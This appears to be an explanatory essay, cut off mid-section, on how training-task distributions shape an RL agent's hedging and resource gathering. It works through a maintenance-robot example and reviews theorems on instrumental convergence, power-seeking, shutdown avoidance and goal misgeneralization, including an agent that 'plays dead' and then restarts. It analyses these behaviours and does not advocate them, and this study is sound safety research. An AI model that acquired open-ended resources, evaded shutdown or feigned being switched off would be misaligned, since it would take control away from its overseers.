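# How the range of training tasks limits the preparation an AI agent learns

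## Hedging, training tasks and the question of limits

An AI agent is a computer program, sometimes with a robot body, that chooses actions to complete a task. It often has to start before it knows what the task will require. For example, a maintenance robot called to the ninth floor of an office building has to load its tray in the basement store room before it finds out whether a pipe is leaking, a fuse has blown or a door has jammed. Each tool takes time to load. If the robot brings only a wrench, it is quick when a pipe is leaking but has to make a second trip otherwise. Over a year of calls, it may well do better to carry a fuse and a screwdriver too, even though it mostly brings them back unused.

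A demand is something a task turns out to require of the agent. A means is anything the agent gathers because it helps meet demands, such as a tool, information or money. An agent hedges when it spends time or other resources now on a means it may not need, as a robot does when it loads a spare fuse without knowing whether one has blown. A fuse meets only one demand, while general-purpose means, such as a master key or a company credit card, help meet many. For software agents, general-purpose means include computing power and login credentials. A robot carrying a spare fuse is little cause for concern. Whether the same learned prudence could become a tendency to collect money and access in another setting depends on how the agent learned it.

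### Learning to prepare

The usual training method is reinforcement learning. The agent tries actions and receives a numerical score, called the reward, for the outcome. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its next action based on what it has observed so far. An episode is one complete attempt at a task.

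To train an agent for more than one task, developers have the training program pick a task at random at the start of each episode, without telling the agent which. The tasks and their probabilities form the training task distribution, and the tasks with a probability above zero are its support. Deployment is the use of the agent after training, on tasks that may follow a different distribution. *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes the distribution available in training from the one of interest afterwards, which may have drifted. Some systems keep learning while in use, but Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, assume separate phases of training and deployment, which makes it easier to see what happens when the tasks change.

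Training across many tasks so that the agent learns to adapt within an episode goes by the name of meta-learning. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, illustrate it with mazes: an agent that trains in one maze learns the way through that maze, while an agent that trains on mazes from a broad class learns a general strategy for exploring new ones. Their review casts the goal of training as an average over tasks. Written for reward (they write it for loss, the same thing with the sign turned round), it is

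J(π) = Σ_θ P(θ) · E[R | π, θ]

Here π is the policy, θ is a task, P(θ) is the probability of drawing that task in training, and E[R | π, θ] is the policy's expected total reward in an episode of that task. A policy that maximizes J when the agent does not know θ in advance is Bayes-optimal.

Trained agents can come very close to this ideal when the tasks are simple. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, chose 14 small problems with known optimal solutions. In four of them, the agent has 20 pulls on two slot machines whose payouts change from episode to episode. Pulling the less promising machine is a simple form of hedging, because it may reduce the immediate reward but gives the agent information that can improve every later pull. After training, the networks earned practically the same reward as the Bayes-optimal policy. Mikulik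 and colleagues caution that this result holds when the network can represent the optimal policy and training converges to it, and that either condition may fail in more complex cases.

### The case for concern

The instrumental convergence thesis, a long-standing argument in AI safety, gives reason to examine general-purpose means closely. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2012 version, certain intermediate aims would help an agent reach a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Acquiring resources is the central example. Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Instrumental convergence* quotes Steve Omohundro's earlier statement of the point: "Almost any goal can be better accomplished by having more of these resources." The entry also lists exceptions, including an agent that is penalized for side effects and whose goals a bounded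 effort can satisfy, which might take only the minimum it needs. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that Bostrom conflates the claim that something would help with many goals with the claim that agents will pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. That agents will pursue power to a catastrophic degree is a further claim, and he finds that the leading arguments do not establish it. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), a study of successive training stages of the language model OLMo-3, also treats the thesis as conditional and its critics as having changed what the evidence must show.

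Uncertainty about the task seems to strengthen the concern. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, formalises instrumental convergence mathematically. It defines the power of a situation as roughly the best total reward an agent could collect from there, averaged over the different rewards it might be pursuing. Situations that leave more options open have at least as much power under most ways of assigning the rewards. This average is also what an agent can expect to collect if it reaches the situation before learning its task, so it measures how well prepared the agent is. The maintenance robot learns its task only after arriving at each call, so one would expect training to favour a well-stocked tray and perhaps, as the calls become more varied, to favour the master key and the credit card over another special tool.

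Ngo and colleagues describe how this might have a lasting effect. Many real-world tasks require resources, so training could consistently reinforce a goal of acquiring them, whatever the individual tasks were for. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli go further in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), conjecturing that sufficiently capable reinforcement learning would, for most settings of the reward, produce policies that tend to seek power in the real world. They present this as speculation.

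However, these arguments do not apply directly to any actual training run. Turner averages over rewards an agent might conceivably have, whereas J averages only over the tasks that developers put into training.

### Two claims about the limit

Suppose that none of the robot's training calls ever requires money. A detour to the accounts office for a credit card then takes time in every episode and never brings any reward, so a policy that makes the detour scores lower than an otherwise identical policy that goes straight upstairs. In the formula, a task outside the support has P(θ) = 0 and contributes nothing to J, however well the policy would handle it. The incentive claim is therefore that training rewards preparation only for demands that occur in training. Ortega and colleagues note in passing that the Bayes-optimal policy is "tailored specifically to the given task distribution." The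 limit also applies to time. In their set-up, rewards after the end of the episode count as zero, so the robot gains nothing by stocking supplies for next week's calls. If all this carries over to behaviour, a narrow family of training tasks should teach only narrow preparation, and developers could keep an agent's preparation modest by choosing its tasks.

The incentive claim is close to a matter of arithmetic, but it is weaker than it may look because it limits only which demands training rewards the agent for preparing for, not how the agent prepares. If one training call in fifty requires the robot to buy a spare part, training may reward it for carrying cash, which could also meet any number of demands that never came up in training. The claim also holds only where useless preparation worsens J. If gathering something useless leaves J unchanged, training gives the agent no reason to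 stop.

The behaviour claim is that the trained agent will therefore prepare only for the demands it met in training. This inference needs support, because J depends only on what a policy does in situations that can arise in training episodes. Two policies that act alike in all of those situations have the same J, even if one of them heads for the accounts office the first time it finds the door open. Ortega and colleagues note that, for the networks they study, accuracy on combinations of input and memory that never occurred in training depends on how well the network generalizes. Assuming that the agent is Bayes-optimal does not help. Such an agent weighs the possible tasks by how well each one explains what it has seen. An observation that is impossible under every training task leaves all the weights at zero, and the definition of Bayes-optimality then no longer determines what the agent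 should do.

Mikulik and colleagues trained their networks on episodes of 20 steps and then ran them for 30. In the published episodes, the networks kept behaving sensibly after step 20, although no reward in training had depended on those later steps. This was harmless, and anyone would have wanted the networks to carry on, but it shows that learned behaviour need not stop where the reward stopped.

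So the behaviour claim needs a premise about generalization, roughly that in new situations the agent keeps preparing for the old demands and no others. That premise can fail because the agent becomes incompetent. A robot, for example, might be unable to find the store room in an unfamiliar building. It can also fail through goal misgeneralization, where the agent stays competent but pursues something other than what it was rewarded for. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran skilfully to the end and generally ignored the coin.

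Predictions that a trained agent will seek power also depend on assumptions. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, prove that a trained agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their proof assumes, among other things, that the agent learns a goal during training, that this goal is picked at random from all the goals that fit its training behaviour, and that the new situation leads to no state the agent has visited before. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that results on instrumental convergence are more likely to predict what future agents do if those agents will have opportunities to gain absolute or near-absolute power. The maintenance robot and most agents in training have no such opportunity.

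Thorstad argues that as systems become more capable and train in a wider range of environments, their misgeneralizations become fewer and milder, much as they do in people. He reports that the language model GPT-4o, asked about a game that rewards opening chests, readily explained why hoarding the keys would be a mistake. An explanation is weaker evidence than behavior, since a system may describe the right policy and follow another. Ngo and colleagues agree that a wider range of tasks would remove many accidental links between reward and features of the environment, but they expect some to survive, such as the link between reward and gathering resources. They and Thorstad disagree about whether a wider range of tasks breaks that link or confirms it, which surely depends on which tasks developers add. Adding ten kinds of repair that need no money would weaken the case for carrying any, while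 adding ten that each need a little would strengthen it.

No single paper seems to present this limiting argument in full. The incentive claim comes from the theory of meta-learning. Research on generalization and goal misgeneralization covers the missing premise, but most of it is about agents that were not hedging.

### Quantity, kind and scope

"Preparing for more than the training demands" covers three different things. In transfer in quantity, the agent gathers more of a means it already gathered in training, as when the robot learned to load two fuses and now loads forty. Langosco and colleagues observed something close to this in a game of keys and chests, where their agent went out of its way to collect keys it could not use. In transfer in kind, the agent gathers means it did not encounter in training, as when a robot that has only ever loaded tools takes a credit card. In transfer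 in scope, the agent continues gathering after the assigned task is finished, as when the robot has replaced the fuse and the lights are on, but it is still stocking up.

Ngo and colleagues use Stuart Russell's example of a robot that fetches coffee. The robot has a reason to stay in working order, because a broken robot fetches nothing, but the reason lasts only as long as the errand. They are more concerned with "broadly-scoped goals", which apply over long periods, at large scales, across many tasks or in unprecedented situations. They suggest that such goals might arise because a goal with fewer restrictions can be simpler for a network to represent. "Follow instructions" is simpler than "follow instructions in English", and the language model InstructGPT, which its developers had trained to follow instructions in English, also followed them in French. By the same reasoning, "gather supplies"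 may be simpler than "gather up to three tools until the repair is done". Applying this reasoning to acquisition is a conjecture, and the French example concerns obedience, which the developers wanted.

How preparation transfers probably also depends on what the agent has learned. Arbital points out that an agent needs no special drive to acquire things. People buy plane tickets to get somewhere, and hardly anyone enjoys buying them. An agent that works out afresh what each task needs would load two fuses and stop, but it might see the use of a credit card at first sight. Its preparation is therefore more likely to transfer to new kinds of resource than to larger amounts. An agent that had only learned a habit of loading fuses might load forty and never notice the card. Arbital accepts that long reinforcement can produce independent drives, such as human curiosity. An experiment that finds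 a habit of hoarding one familiar object is therefore weak evidence about whether the same agent would recognise money as useful.

Open-ended acquisition is the gathering of general-purpose means with no stopping point set by the task. An agent trained only on narrow means and bounded tasks would need transfer in quantity, kind and scope to get there. A robot that transferred only in quantity might fill a tray with forty fuses. Transfer only in kind might lead it to buy one spare part with a credit card and then hand the card back, which is sensible. If it transferred only in scope, it might keep loading wrenches after the repair, which would be a nuisance. An agent that earned its training reward partly by obtaining money, computing power or credentials would need transfer only in quantity and scope, because its training already covered general-purpose means.

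## Which preparations training rewards

Comparing two policies that differ in a single item of preparation makes the incentive claim exact. Suppose that the maintenance robot is in the store room with a set of means S on its tray and could add one more, m, at a cost c in time or other lost reward. Let V_θ(S) be the reward it can expect on task θ if it sets off with S and makes the best use of it. Without m, its average over the training tasks is Σ_θ P(θ) · V_θ(S). With m, the average is Σ_θ P(θ) · V_θ(S with m), less the cost c. Taking m therefore raises J if and only if

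Σ_θ P(θ) · [V_θ(S with m) − V_θ(S)] > c

The term in brackets is the value m adds on task θ. It is zero if m is of no use on the task or if something in S already serves the same purpose. Tasks outside the support contribute nothing to the sum, however much m would add on them. V_θ(S) also includes the value of whatever the robot can still do once the demand is known. If it can go back to the basement for a forgotten fuse, then carrying the fuse from the start is worth only the saved trip, which may be much less than the value of the repair.

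The formula assumes that the robot finds out which task it has as soon as it finishes preparing. If it finds out more slowly, V_θ has to be its reward on task θ under a single plan that suits all the tasks still possible, but the comparison works the same way. The test also considers one item at a time, so it can miss items that are worth carrying only together, such as a torch and a battery. Finding the best preparation means comparing whole sets of items.

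### A worked example

Suppose every episode brings one demand, meeting it is worth 10, and the robot has no time for a second trip. Getting a tool that serves only one particular demand subtracts 2 from that value, while getting one unit of money, which serves any demand, subtracts 4.

In a narrow mix of tasks, demand A arises with probability 0.9 and demand B with probability 0.1. Putting tool A on the tray adds 0.9 × 10 = 9 to the expected reward and carries a penalty of 2, for a net reward of 7. Adding tool B as well would gain only 0.1 × 10 = 1, which is less than its penalty. Adding money instead of tool B would gain the same 1, because tool A already covers demand A. Money alone would meet both demands, but its penalty of 4 would leave a net reward of only 10 − 4 = 6.

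In a broader mix, A has probability 0.6, B has 0.3 and C has 0.1. Tool A alone now nets 4. Tool B adds 3 for a cost of 2, bringing the total to 5, and tool C would add only 1. Money still nets 6, which is now more than any set of tools nets.

| What the robot takes | Total cost | Net reward with A 0.9, B 0.1 | Net reward with A 0.6, B 0.3, C 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tool A | 2 | 7 | 4 |
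| Tools A and B | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Tools A, B and C | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| One unit of money | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Tool A and one unit of money | 6 | 4 | 4 |

So breadth can make a general-purpose means the best choice even though no individual task favours it. A robot that knew its demand in advance would always take the matching tool and net 8. Breadth here means both how many demands there are and how evenly probability is spread over them. At these prices, money is the single best choice exactly when there are at least three possible demands and the most common one has a probability below 0.8. Adding a hundred rare demands to the narrow mix does not change the best choice as long as A's probability stays at 0.9. With ten equally likely demands, no tool is worth its cost, while money still nets 6. The result also depends on prices, because if money cost more than 5, the robot would do better with tools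 A and B even in the broader mix.

Training may also fail to find the best choice. A robot that already carries tools A and B in the broader mix nets 5. Adding money lowers this to 2, adding tool C lowers it to 4, and leaving out either tool also lowers it. The robot can reach 6 only by replacing both tools with money. A training process that tried only one change at a time would stop at the two tools, so the formula describes what training rewards, which may not be what training produces.

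### How much, and for which demands

A second unit of money adds nothing in the example, because each episode has only one demand and the first unit meets it. If episodes can have several demands worth 10 each, the second unit adds 10 times the probability of at least two demands, the third adds 10 times the probability of at least three, and so on. If half of all episodes had two demands and none had more, a robot that relied on money alone should take two units and leave the third. Training therefore never rewards taking more of a means than some task in the support can use. Longer episodes raise this limit. If one tray had to serve three calls in a row from the narrow mix, a reusable tool B would add an expected 3, enough to make it worth taking, although it is not worth taking for a single call.

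The limit holds only when money is purely a means to another goal. If developers scored a trading program on its closing bank balance, more money would always raise its reward.

Training discourages surplus only if acquiring it lowers J. Otherwise, a policy that takes forty units of money has the same J as one that takes a single unit. Developers often penalize surplus unintentionally, because most reinforcement learning discounts later rewards. Mikulik and colleagues, for example, multiplied rewards by 0.95 for each step of delay in their slot-machine tasks. At that rate, a detour of one step before the repair reduces a reward of 10 to 9.5. But discounting does not penalize taking a box of forty fuses if picking it up takes no longer than picking up a box of two.

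Finally, money can meet demands that played no part in the robot's learning to take it. Suppose the robot trained on the broader mix, learned to take money, and now faces a demand D that never occurred in training. It can use the money to meet D if it recognises what to buy. If half of the deployed tasks bring D and the rest follow the old mix, a robot with money can still net 6. If money had cost 6 in training, the robot would have learned to take tools A and B instead, which net only 0.5 on these deployed tasks.

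### Bayes-optimal policies

A Bayes-optimal policy makes these comparisons correctly at every step, over all sets of means and all plans for using them. After each observation, it multiplies the probability of each task by how likely the observation was under that task, then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose demand B in the narrow mix is a blown fuse, and the robot notices on its way to the store room that the lights are out. The lights are out in eight out of ten episodes with a blown fuse and in one out of ten other episodes, so the probability of B rises from 0.1 to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09), or about 0.47. Tool A alone now nets 3.3, while both tools together, or money alone, net 6, so tool A alone is no longer the best preparation even though the training distribution is the same.

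The same test applies to information. If the robot could telephone the ninth floor and learn the demand before loading its tray, it would net 8 less the cost of the call. The call is worth making if it costs less than 1 in the narrow mix or less than 2 in the broader one, and a robot that makes it no longer needs money. *VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) describes the general principle that a Bayes-optimal agent reduces its uncertainty only insofar as this raises its expected reward within the time available. In the paper's example, an agent has to find a goal hidden in a marked part of a grid. The Bayes-optimal agent searches that part systematically and ignores the squares outside it, because the goal has zero probability of being there.

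Some agents that account for uncertainty do not hedge this way. Thompson sampling, a common shortcut, picks one task at random according to the current probabilities and acts as if that task were certain. In the broader mix, such an agent takes tool A, B or C with probability 0.6, 0.3 or 0.1. It never takes money, because the matching tool is better for any known demand. It holds the right tool in 46% of episodes and nets 2.6 on average, compared with 6 for the Bayes-optimal choice.

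The training method can therefore determine whether an agent learns to hedge. Ortega and colleagues show how to train a network to act as a Thompson sampler by having it predict the actions of an expert who knows the task. In the example, that expert would always choose the matching tool, so the network would never see anyone take money. Reinforcement learning on the same episodes would favour taking money, because the network would be scored on outcomes without being told the task.

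J also measures only average reward. As Ortega and colleagues note, a policy that maximizes an average ignores how much outcomes vary and can be brittle when the model of the world is wrong. In the narrow mix, the best policy fails in one episode out of ten. Developers who want more caution can change the task probabilities based on the agent's performance. If they raised the share of B from 0.1 to 0.3 because the robot kept failing there, taking tool A alone would net 5, while taking both tools would net 6, as would taking money. Efforts to make an agent more reliable may therefore lead it to hedge more.

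### How close trained networks come

Computing a Bayes-optimal policy directly is feasible only for the smallest problems, so these provide the best evidence that training finds one. In the grid illustration, Zintgraf and colleagues gave agents six consecutive attempts of 15 steps each at the same hidden goal. From the second attempt onwards, the Bayes-optimal agent performed as well as an agent that already knew the goal. Their trained agent did so from the third attempt, while Thompson sampling needed all six.

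Mikulik and colleagues made the most thorough comparison, training networks on ten prediction problems as well as the four slot-machine problems. In each episode of a prediction problem, a hidden source, such as a biased coin, generated data, and the network had to give probabilities for the next observation. The optimal answers have simple formulas, which show how much the answers depend on the training distribution. When every bias of the coin is equally likely, the best first prediction for heads is 1/2, rising to 2/3 after one head. In another version, where most training coins favoured tails, these predictions are 1/6 and 2/7. A network that gives the second pair of answers has learned the frequencies of its training tasks as well as a method for learning about coins.

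For the prediction problems, the researchers measured the gap between the network's probabilities and the optimal ones at each of the 20 steps. For the slot machines, they compared total rewards, because different sequences of pulls can be equally good. They ran 500 test episodes for each problem and trained ten networks from different random starting points. By the end of training, the networks' predictions and slot-machine play were virtually indistinguishable from optimal. The separate training runs differed early on but converged on the same behaviour. This is strong evidence that training can produce optimal hedging with information. However, comparing rewards cannot detect surplus preparation that carries no penalty, such as an agent carrying forty fuses when two would be enough.

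Mikulik and colleagues also examined how the networks worked. For slot machines that either pay or do not, an optimal agent needs to remember only the number of successes and failures on each machine. The researchers trained a second network to translate the first network's memory into this kind of tally, and found that an optimal agent starting from the translated tally would act almost exactly as the first network did. Translating the tally back into the network's memory sometimes worked poorly. They suspect that the networks remembered more than they needed. For example, a coin that lands heads then tails calls for the same predictions as one that lands tails then heads, but a network may store the two sequences differently. They point out that training did not push the networks to keep their memories minimal. If they are right, the extra memory is a small instance of free surplus, in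 memory rather than in tools or money.

A follow-up, *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025), applied the same translation test to a problem with two slot machines. Networks that also learned to predict their observations matched the optimal agent's internal record better than networks trained on reward alone. A network can therefore behave well with an imperfect internal record of the task, but such a network might act differently from the optimal agent in situations that training did not include.

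Two features of the experiments limit what can be concluded from them about preparation. None of the 14 problems let the agent acquire and keep anything except information, so there were no tools or money to collect. The problems were also small enough for the networks to master. When Mikulik and colleagues replaced the network's memory with a short window of recent steps, performance fell dramatically, and on some problems it never fully recovered even with a window as long as the episode. Ortega and colleagues describe the idea that training finds the best policy as a very strong assumption, because in the worst case the number of distinct histories a network must handle grows exponentially with task length.

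### When the tasks change

A policy that is optimal for one distribution may be poor for another, but several theorems limit how much reward it can lose. Rimon, Tamar and Adler (2022), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks*, consider an agent that is Bayes-optimal for an estimated distribution P when the tasks really come from Q. Its average reward falls short of the best possible by at most

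2 · C · T · Σ_θ |P(θ) − Q(θ)|

where C is the largest reward or cost in a single step and T is the number of steps, so that C · T is the most that can be at stake in an episode. The reasoning is short. Changing the distribution from P to Q can alter the average reward of any policy by at most C · T times the difference between them. In the worst case, it lowers the agent's average by that much and raises the average of the best alternative by as much again.

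The limit is zero when the two distributions match and grows steadily as they diverge. It can be far above the actual loss. Suppose the robot trained on the broader mix, where it learned to take money, and now faces the narrow mix. The probabilities differ by 0.3 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.1 for C, a total of 0.6. With 10 at stake in an episode, the theorem limits the loss to 12, but the actual loss is 1, the difference between 7 for tool A and 6 for money. The limit also doesn't depend on what the agent carries. When the new demand D appeared in the earlier example, the robot with money and the robot with two tools faced the same change in distribution. The limit is therefore 20 for both, although the robot with money could still net 6 and the other only 0.5.

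Liu (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, where OOD stands for "out of distribution", limits a different gap, between the agent's average reward on its training tasks and its average on new ones. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the limit has three parts. One reflects how far the agent depends on the particular training tasks it happened to get, and it shrinks as their number grows. Another reflects what the agent picks up while adapting to each task, and it remains even with infinitely many training tasks. The part due to the change in distribution is

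√(2 · D(P‖Q)) / (1 − γ), with D(P‖Q) = Σ_θ P(θ) · log(P(θ) / Q(θ))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much P differs from Q, and γ is the discount applied at each step. With γ = 0.95 the divisor is 0.05, so the same change in tasks permits a gap 20 times as large as it would for an agent that considered only the next step. Liu also breaks the divergence down into changes in the starting situation, the consequences of actions and the rewards. For the robot, these would be a different starting basement, lifts that work differently and new kinds of repair. An analyst could then see which change loosens the guarantee.

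The divergence is zero when the distributions match, but it responds very differently to tasks that disappear after training and tasks that first appear in deployment. If training included demand C and deployment never does, Q(C) is zero and the divergence is infinite, even though preparing for C may not have harmed the robot's performance. Liu acknowledges that the divergence can be unbounded and separately analyses training on a broad set of tasks and testing on a subset. That analysis suggests that adding training tasks with little relation to the target tasks may not improve the guarantee. If a completely new demand D arises in one deployed episode out of ten and the old demands keep their relative frequencies, the divergence is only log(1/0.9), or about 0.1. This small value makes sense for average reward, because the new demand is rare, but it could be misleading for a safety question,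 because the rare episodes may be the ones that matter.

Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, studied what happens when an agent starts with the wrong probabilities. If a task lasts long enough, it usually suffices that the agent gives the true situation some probability above zero, because the evidence eventually takes over. A news site that has only a few chances to interest a new visitor does not have that long. For Thompson sampling over H steps, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the wrong starting probabilities change the expected total reward by at most

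2 · H² · ε · B

where B is the largest possible difference in average reward between two actions, and ε is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. The number of steps enters twice because the error can affect the choice at each step, and one different choice can affect all the reward that follows. With 20 steps and B = 1, a distance of 0.01 allows a loss of 8 out of a possible 20, and at 0.025 the theorem no longer guarantees anything. The worst case really can be this bad, up to a constant factor, at least when there are many more actions than steps.

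Thompson sampling never takes money in the example, so this result has little direct bearing on hedging. Simchowitz and colleagues extend the result to a wider class of methods, including some that look ahead, as long as a small change in the agent's beliefs leads to only a small change in its actions. The class excludes an agent that always tries an option if it has any chance of being the best. One of their experiments had six options with related payoffs and ten choices per episode. An agent that learned only the average payoff of each option did markedly worse than one that also learned which payoffs tended to rise and fall together. For a robot, the equivalent would be learning that leaks and blown fuses often occur together, which affects whether it should carry tools for both.

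These theorems hold even if the agent behaves strangely on unfamiliar tasks. Simchowitz and colleagues allow the agent to have any beliefs after a history that its starting probabilities had ruled out. Their limit still holds because such histories are rare when the two distributions are close. An agent could collect money in every one of those rare episodes and stay within the limit.

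## Policies that agree in training and differ afterwards

An agent's behavior in rare or unfamiliar episodes depends on which policy training happened to produce. Suppose that in every training episode the store room holds one wrench and one fuse, the call turns out to be for a leak or a blown fuse, and each item is worth the time it takes to load. The best preparation is to take both, and at least four quite different policies do so.

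The robot may follow a checklist: load a wrench, load a fuse, go upstairs. It may be a planner that estimates which demands are likely and loads an item when it expects a net benefit. It may have a general rule to keep its options open, loading whatever would let it do more later without estimating how likely it is to need each item. Or it may be attached to the tools themselves and load wrenches and fuses wherever it finds them. In training, all four robots leave the basement with the same items on the tray and earn the same reward in every episode. More episodes of the same kind would not distinguish them, but a change in the building could.

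| Policy | A window is broken, and the store room now stocks boards | The store room holds forty fuses, but the building no longer uses them | A company credit card is within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | Loads a wrench and a fuse, and cannot fix the window | Loads one fuse, as before | Leaves the card |
| Planner | Loads a board if it considers a broken window likely enough | Loads no fuses, once it knows they are useless | Takes the card if the likely purchases are worth the detour |
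| Keeping options open | Loads a board, however unlikely a broken window is | Loads no fuses, if it can tell that they no longer make anything possible | Takes the card, even if every likely repair needs only tools |
| Attachment to the tools | Loads a wrench and a fuse, and leaves the boards | Loads all forty | Leaves the card, unless something about it resembles the tools |

The planner's behaviour depends on its beliefs. If it gives probability only to leaks and blown fuses, it has no use for a board or a card and acts much like the checklist. If it has somehow learned more about buildings, it may take both. The policies also differ in when they stop. The checklist stops after its last item, the planner when no further preparation is worthwhile, and the attached robot when it runs out of fuses or room. The rule of keeping options open has no stopping point, because one more resource nearly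 always makes something else possible.

Even that rule often gives no clear prediction because, as *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* points out, an agent's options in many situations cannot be ranked by power. If the tray has room for only a wrench or a fuse, neither choice lets the robot do everything the other would. A card that can buy either item ranks above both, so the rule matters most when one of the options is a general-purpose means.

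Whether the policies score equally depends on what training leaves out. If some training episodes had forty useless fuses on the shelf, and each took a few seconds to load, the attached robot would score lower than the planner. The planner and a robot that keeps its options open would still score the same in those episodes. Defending the behaviour claim requires showing either which of the tied policies training tends to produce, or that the new situation is too similar to the old one for the policies to act differently.

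### Counting the goals that fit

Krakovna and Kramar compare tied policies by counting goals. They assume that a trained agent has a goal, which they represent as a reward for each state of the world and which may differ from the reward the developers used. The training-compatible goal set contains every goal for which the agent takes the best available action in each state it visited in training. For the agent that ran past the coin, the set includes goals that reward reaching the coin and goals that reward reaching the end of the level. Krakovna and Kramar let rewards be swapped freely among states the agent never visited.

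Strictly, this freedom requires that the agent could not have reached the unvisited states. If the accounts office was open throughout training and the robot never went in, its behaviour would not fit a goal that gave a high reward for holding the card, because going in would have been the better action. If the office was locked, the same behaviour would fit that goal. An agent's failure to visit a state in training is therefore some evidence about its goal only if the agent could have reached that state.

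The theorem concerns a new state in which one action shuts the agent down and all the others keep it running. Shutdown leads to a final state whose reward the agent collects once. An agent that keeps running can reach other states and return to them repeatedly, collecting their rewards each time. If a goal compatible with training makes shutdown the best choice, the final state must have a higher reward than any of these repeatable states. Swapping its reward with that of one repeatable state gives another goal that fits training equally well but favours staying on. With n repeatable states there are n such swaps, and each produces a different goal. So for every compatible goal that favours shutdown, at least n favour avoiding it. This means that at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals lead to avoidance, or 90% when there are nine repeatable states.

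The discount on later rewards must be mild enough for repeated visits to count. With a discount factor of 0.95 per step, a state where the agent can stay qualifies if the agent can reach it within 59 steps. The proof also assumes finitely many states and actions and no negative rewards. It applies a more general result from *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, which covers many kinds of decision-maker, including some that are far from optimal.

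*The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override of AI systems, describes Krakovna and Kramar's result as analytic, not experimental. It observes that they replace the idealization that the agent is optimal with the idealization that its goal is compatible with training. It also cites Turner's own warning that trained policies do not optimize reward. A robot that follows a checklist, for instance, might not have the kind of goal the theorem requires.

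The assumption that all compatible goals are equally likely seems harder to defend. It makes a goal of getting things repaired everywhere no more likely than a goal that matches it in the training buildings but assigns rewards at random elsewhere. Training presumably favours some of these goals over others. Thorstad draws a similar lesson from the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who shows that three constraints on what artificial agents may desire leave few instrumentally convergent goals. Predicting that an agent will seek power therefore requires more substantial assumptions about its nature and motivations.

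The theorem also does not directly cover acquisition. The same kind of counting might favour taking the credit card if the card gave the robot access to more repeatable states than it could otherwise reach. But shutdown is a special case because it leads to a single dead end, whereas a robot that leaves the card on the desk can still do a great deal.

### When the change is small

Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, ask whether an agent known to be safe in one environment remains safe in a similar one. They count an agent as safe if it ends up in one of a set of safe states, which the analyst chooses and the agent cannot leave. These might be the states in which the agent has shut down within five minutes or, for the maintenance robot, those in which it has switched itself off with at most one fuse on its tray.

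Their first theorem applies to agents that earn close to the highest possible reward under a reward function the analyst knows. Suppose every policy within ε of the optimum reaches a safe state in at most N steps on average. Then in a sufficiently similar environment, every policy within ε/2 of the optimum reaches one in at most N + 1 steps on average. The similarity measure is recursive, in that two states are close if each action brings similar rewards in both and leads to states that are themselves close.

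The theorem also requires that no unsafe state lie too close to a safe one. Gunter and colleagues show why with an agent that "plays dead". They reroute every path to shutdown into a state that looks almost the same, but which the agent has a small chance of leaving at each step. If that chance is one in a thousand, the agent would appear to be switched off for a thousand steps on average and then start up again. This change to the environment can be arbitrarily small, but after it is made, the near-optimal policies never reach a safe state.

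Surplus preparation can violate the same condition. Nothing happens after the maintenance robot switches itself off, so its future rewards are identical whether it is off with one fuse or with forty. The distance between these two states is therefore zero by this measure, although only the state with one fuse is safe by the definition above. The theorem then gives no guarantee against a robot that takes surplus fuses when doing so doesn't lower its reward.

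The theorem also applies only to policies that remain near-optimal in the new environment. The planner may meet this condition, but a checklist that fails at broken windows or a robot that spends its time collecting fuses does not. Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that this approach does not avoid goal misgeneralization.

A second theorem covers any fixed policy whose choices change only gradually as its input changes. They have language models particularly in mind. A language model represents its input internally as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and similar inputs have embeddings that lie close together. For a small enough change in the environment, the probability of ending in a safe state falls by less than

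size of change × L · (1 + L) · number of safe states, where L = 1 / (1 − λ)

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that is closer to 1 the longer the agent can continue before stopping. With one safe state and λ = 0.9, the multiplier is 110, so a change of 0.001 could lower the probability by up to 0.11. At λ = 0.99, the multiplier is 10,100, and the same change could remove the guarantee altogether. The change also grows with the number of states, which is enormous for a language model.

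This theorem applies to all four robots because it doesn't depend on why a policy acts as it does. But a broken window or an open accounts office is unlikely to count as a small change. Gunter and colleagues concede that the permitted changes may be too small for any practical scheme. They add that a more capable model is better at distinguishing tests from deployment, so its embeddings of the two move further apart and the guarantee weakens. Their definition of safety is also lenient, because an agent that resists shutdown for a while and then shuts down still counts as safe.

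### The goals that networks learn

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) give direct evidence on which of the many compatible goals a network learns. They trained agents to find an object in small mazes, drawn as images on an 8-by-8 grid, with a new maze for every episode. The object had one of three colours and one of four shapes. Reaching it gave a reward of 1 and ended the episode, every other step gave a reward of −0.1, and an episode lasted at most 200 steps.

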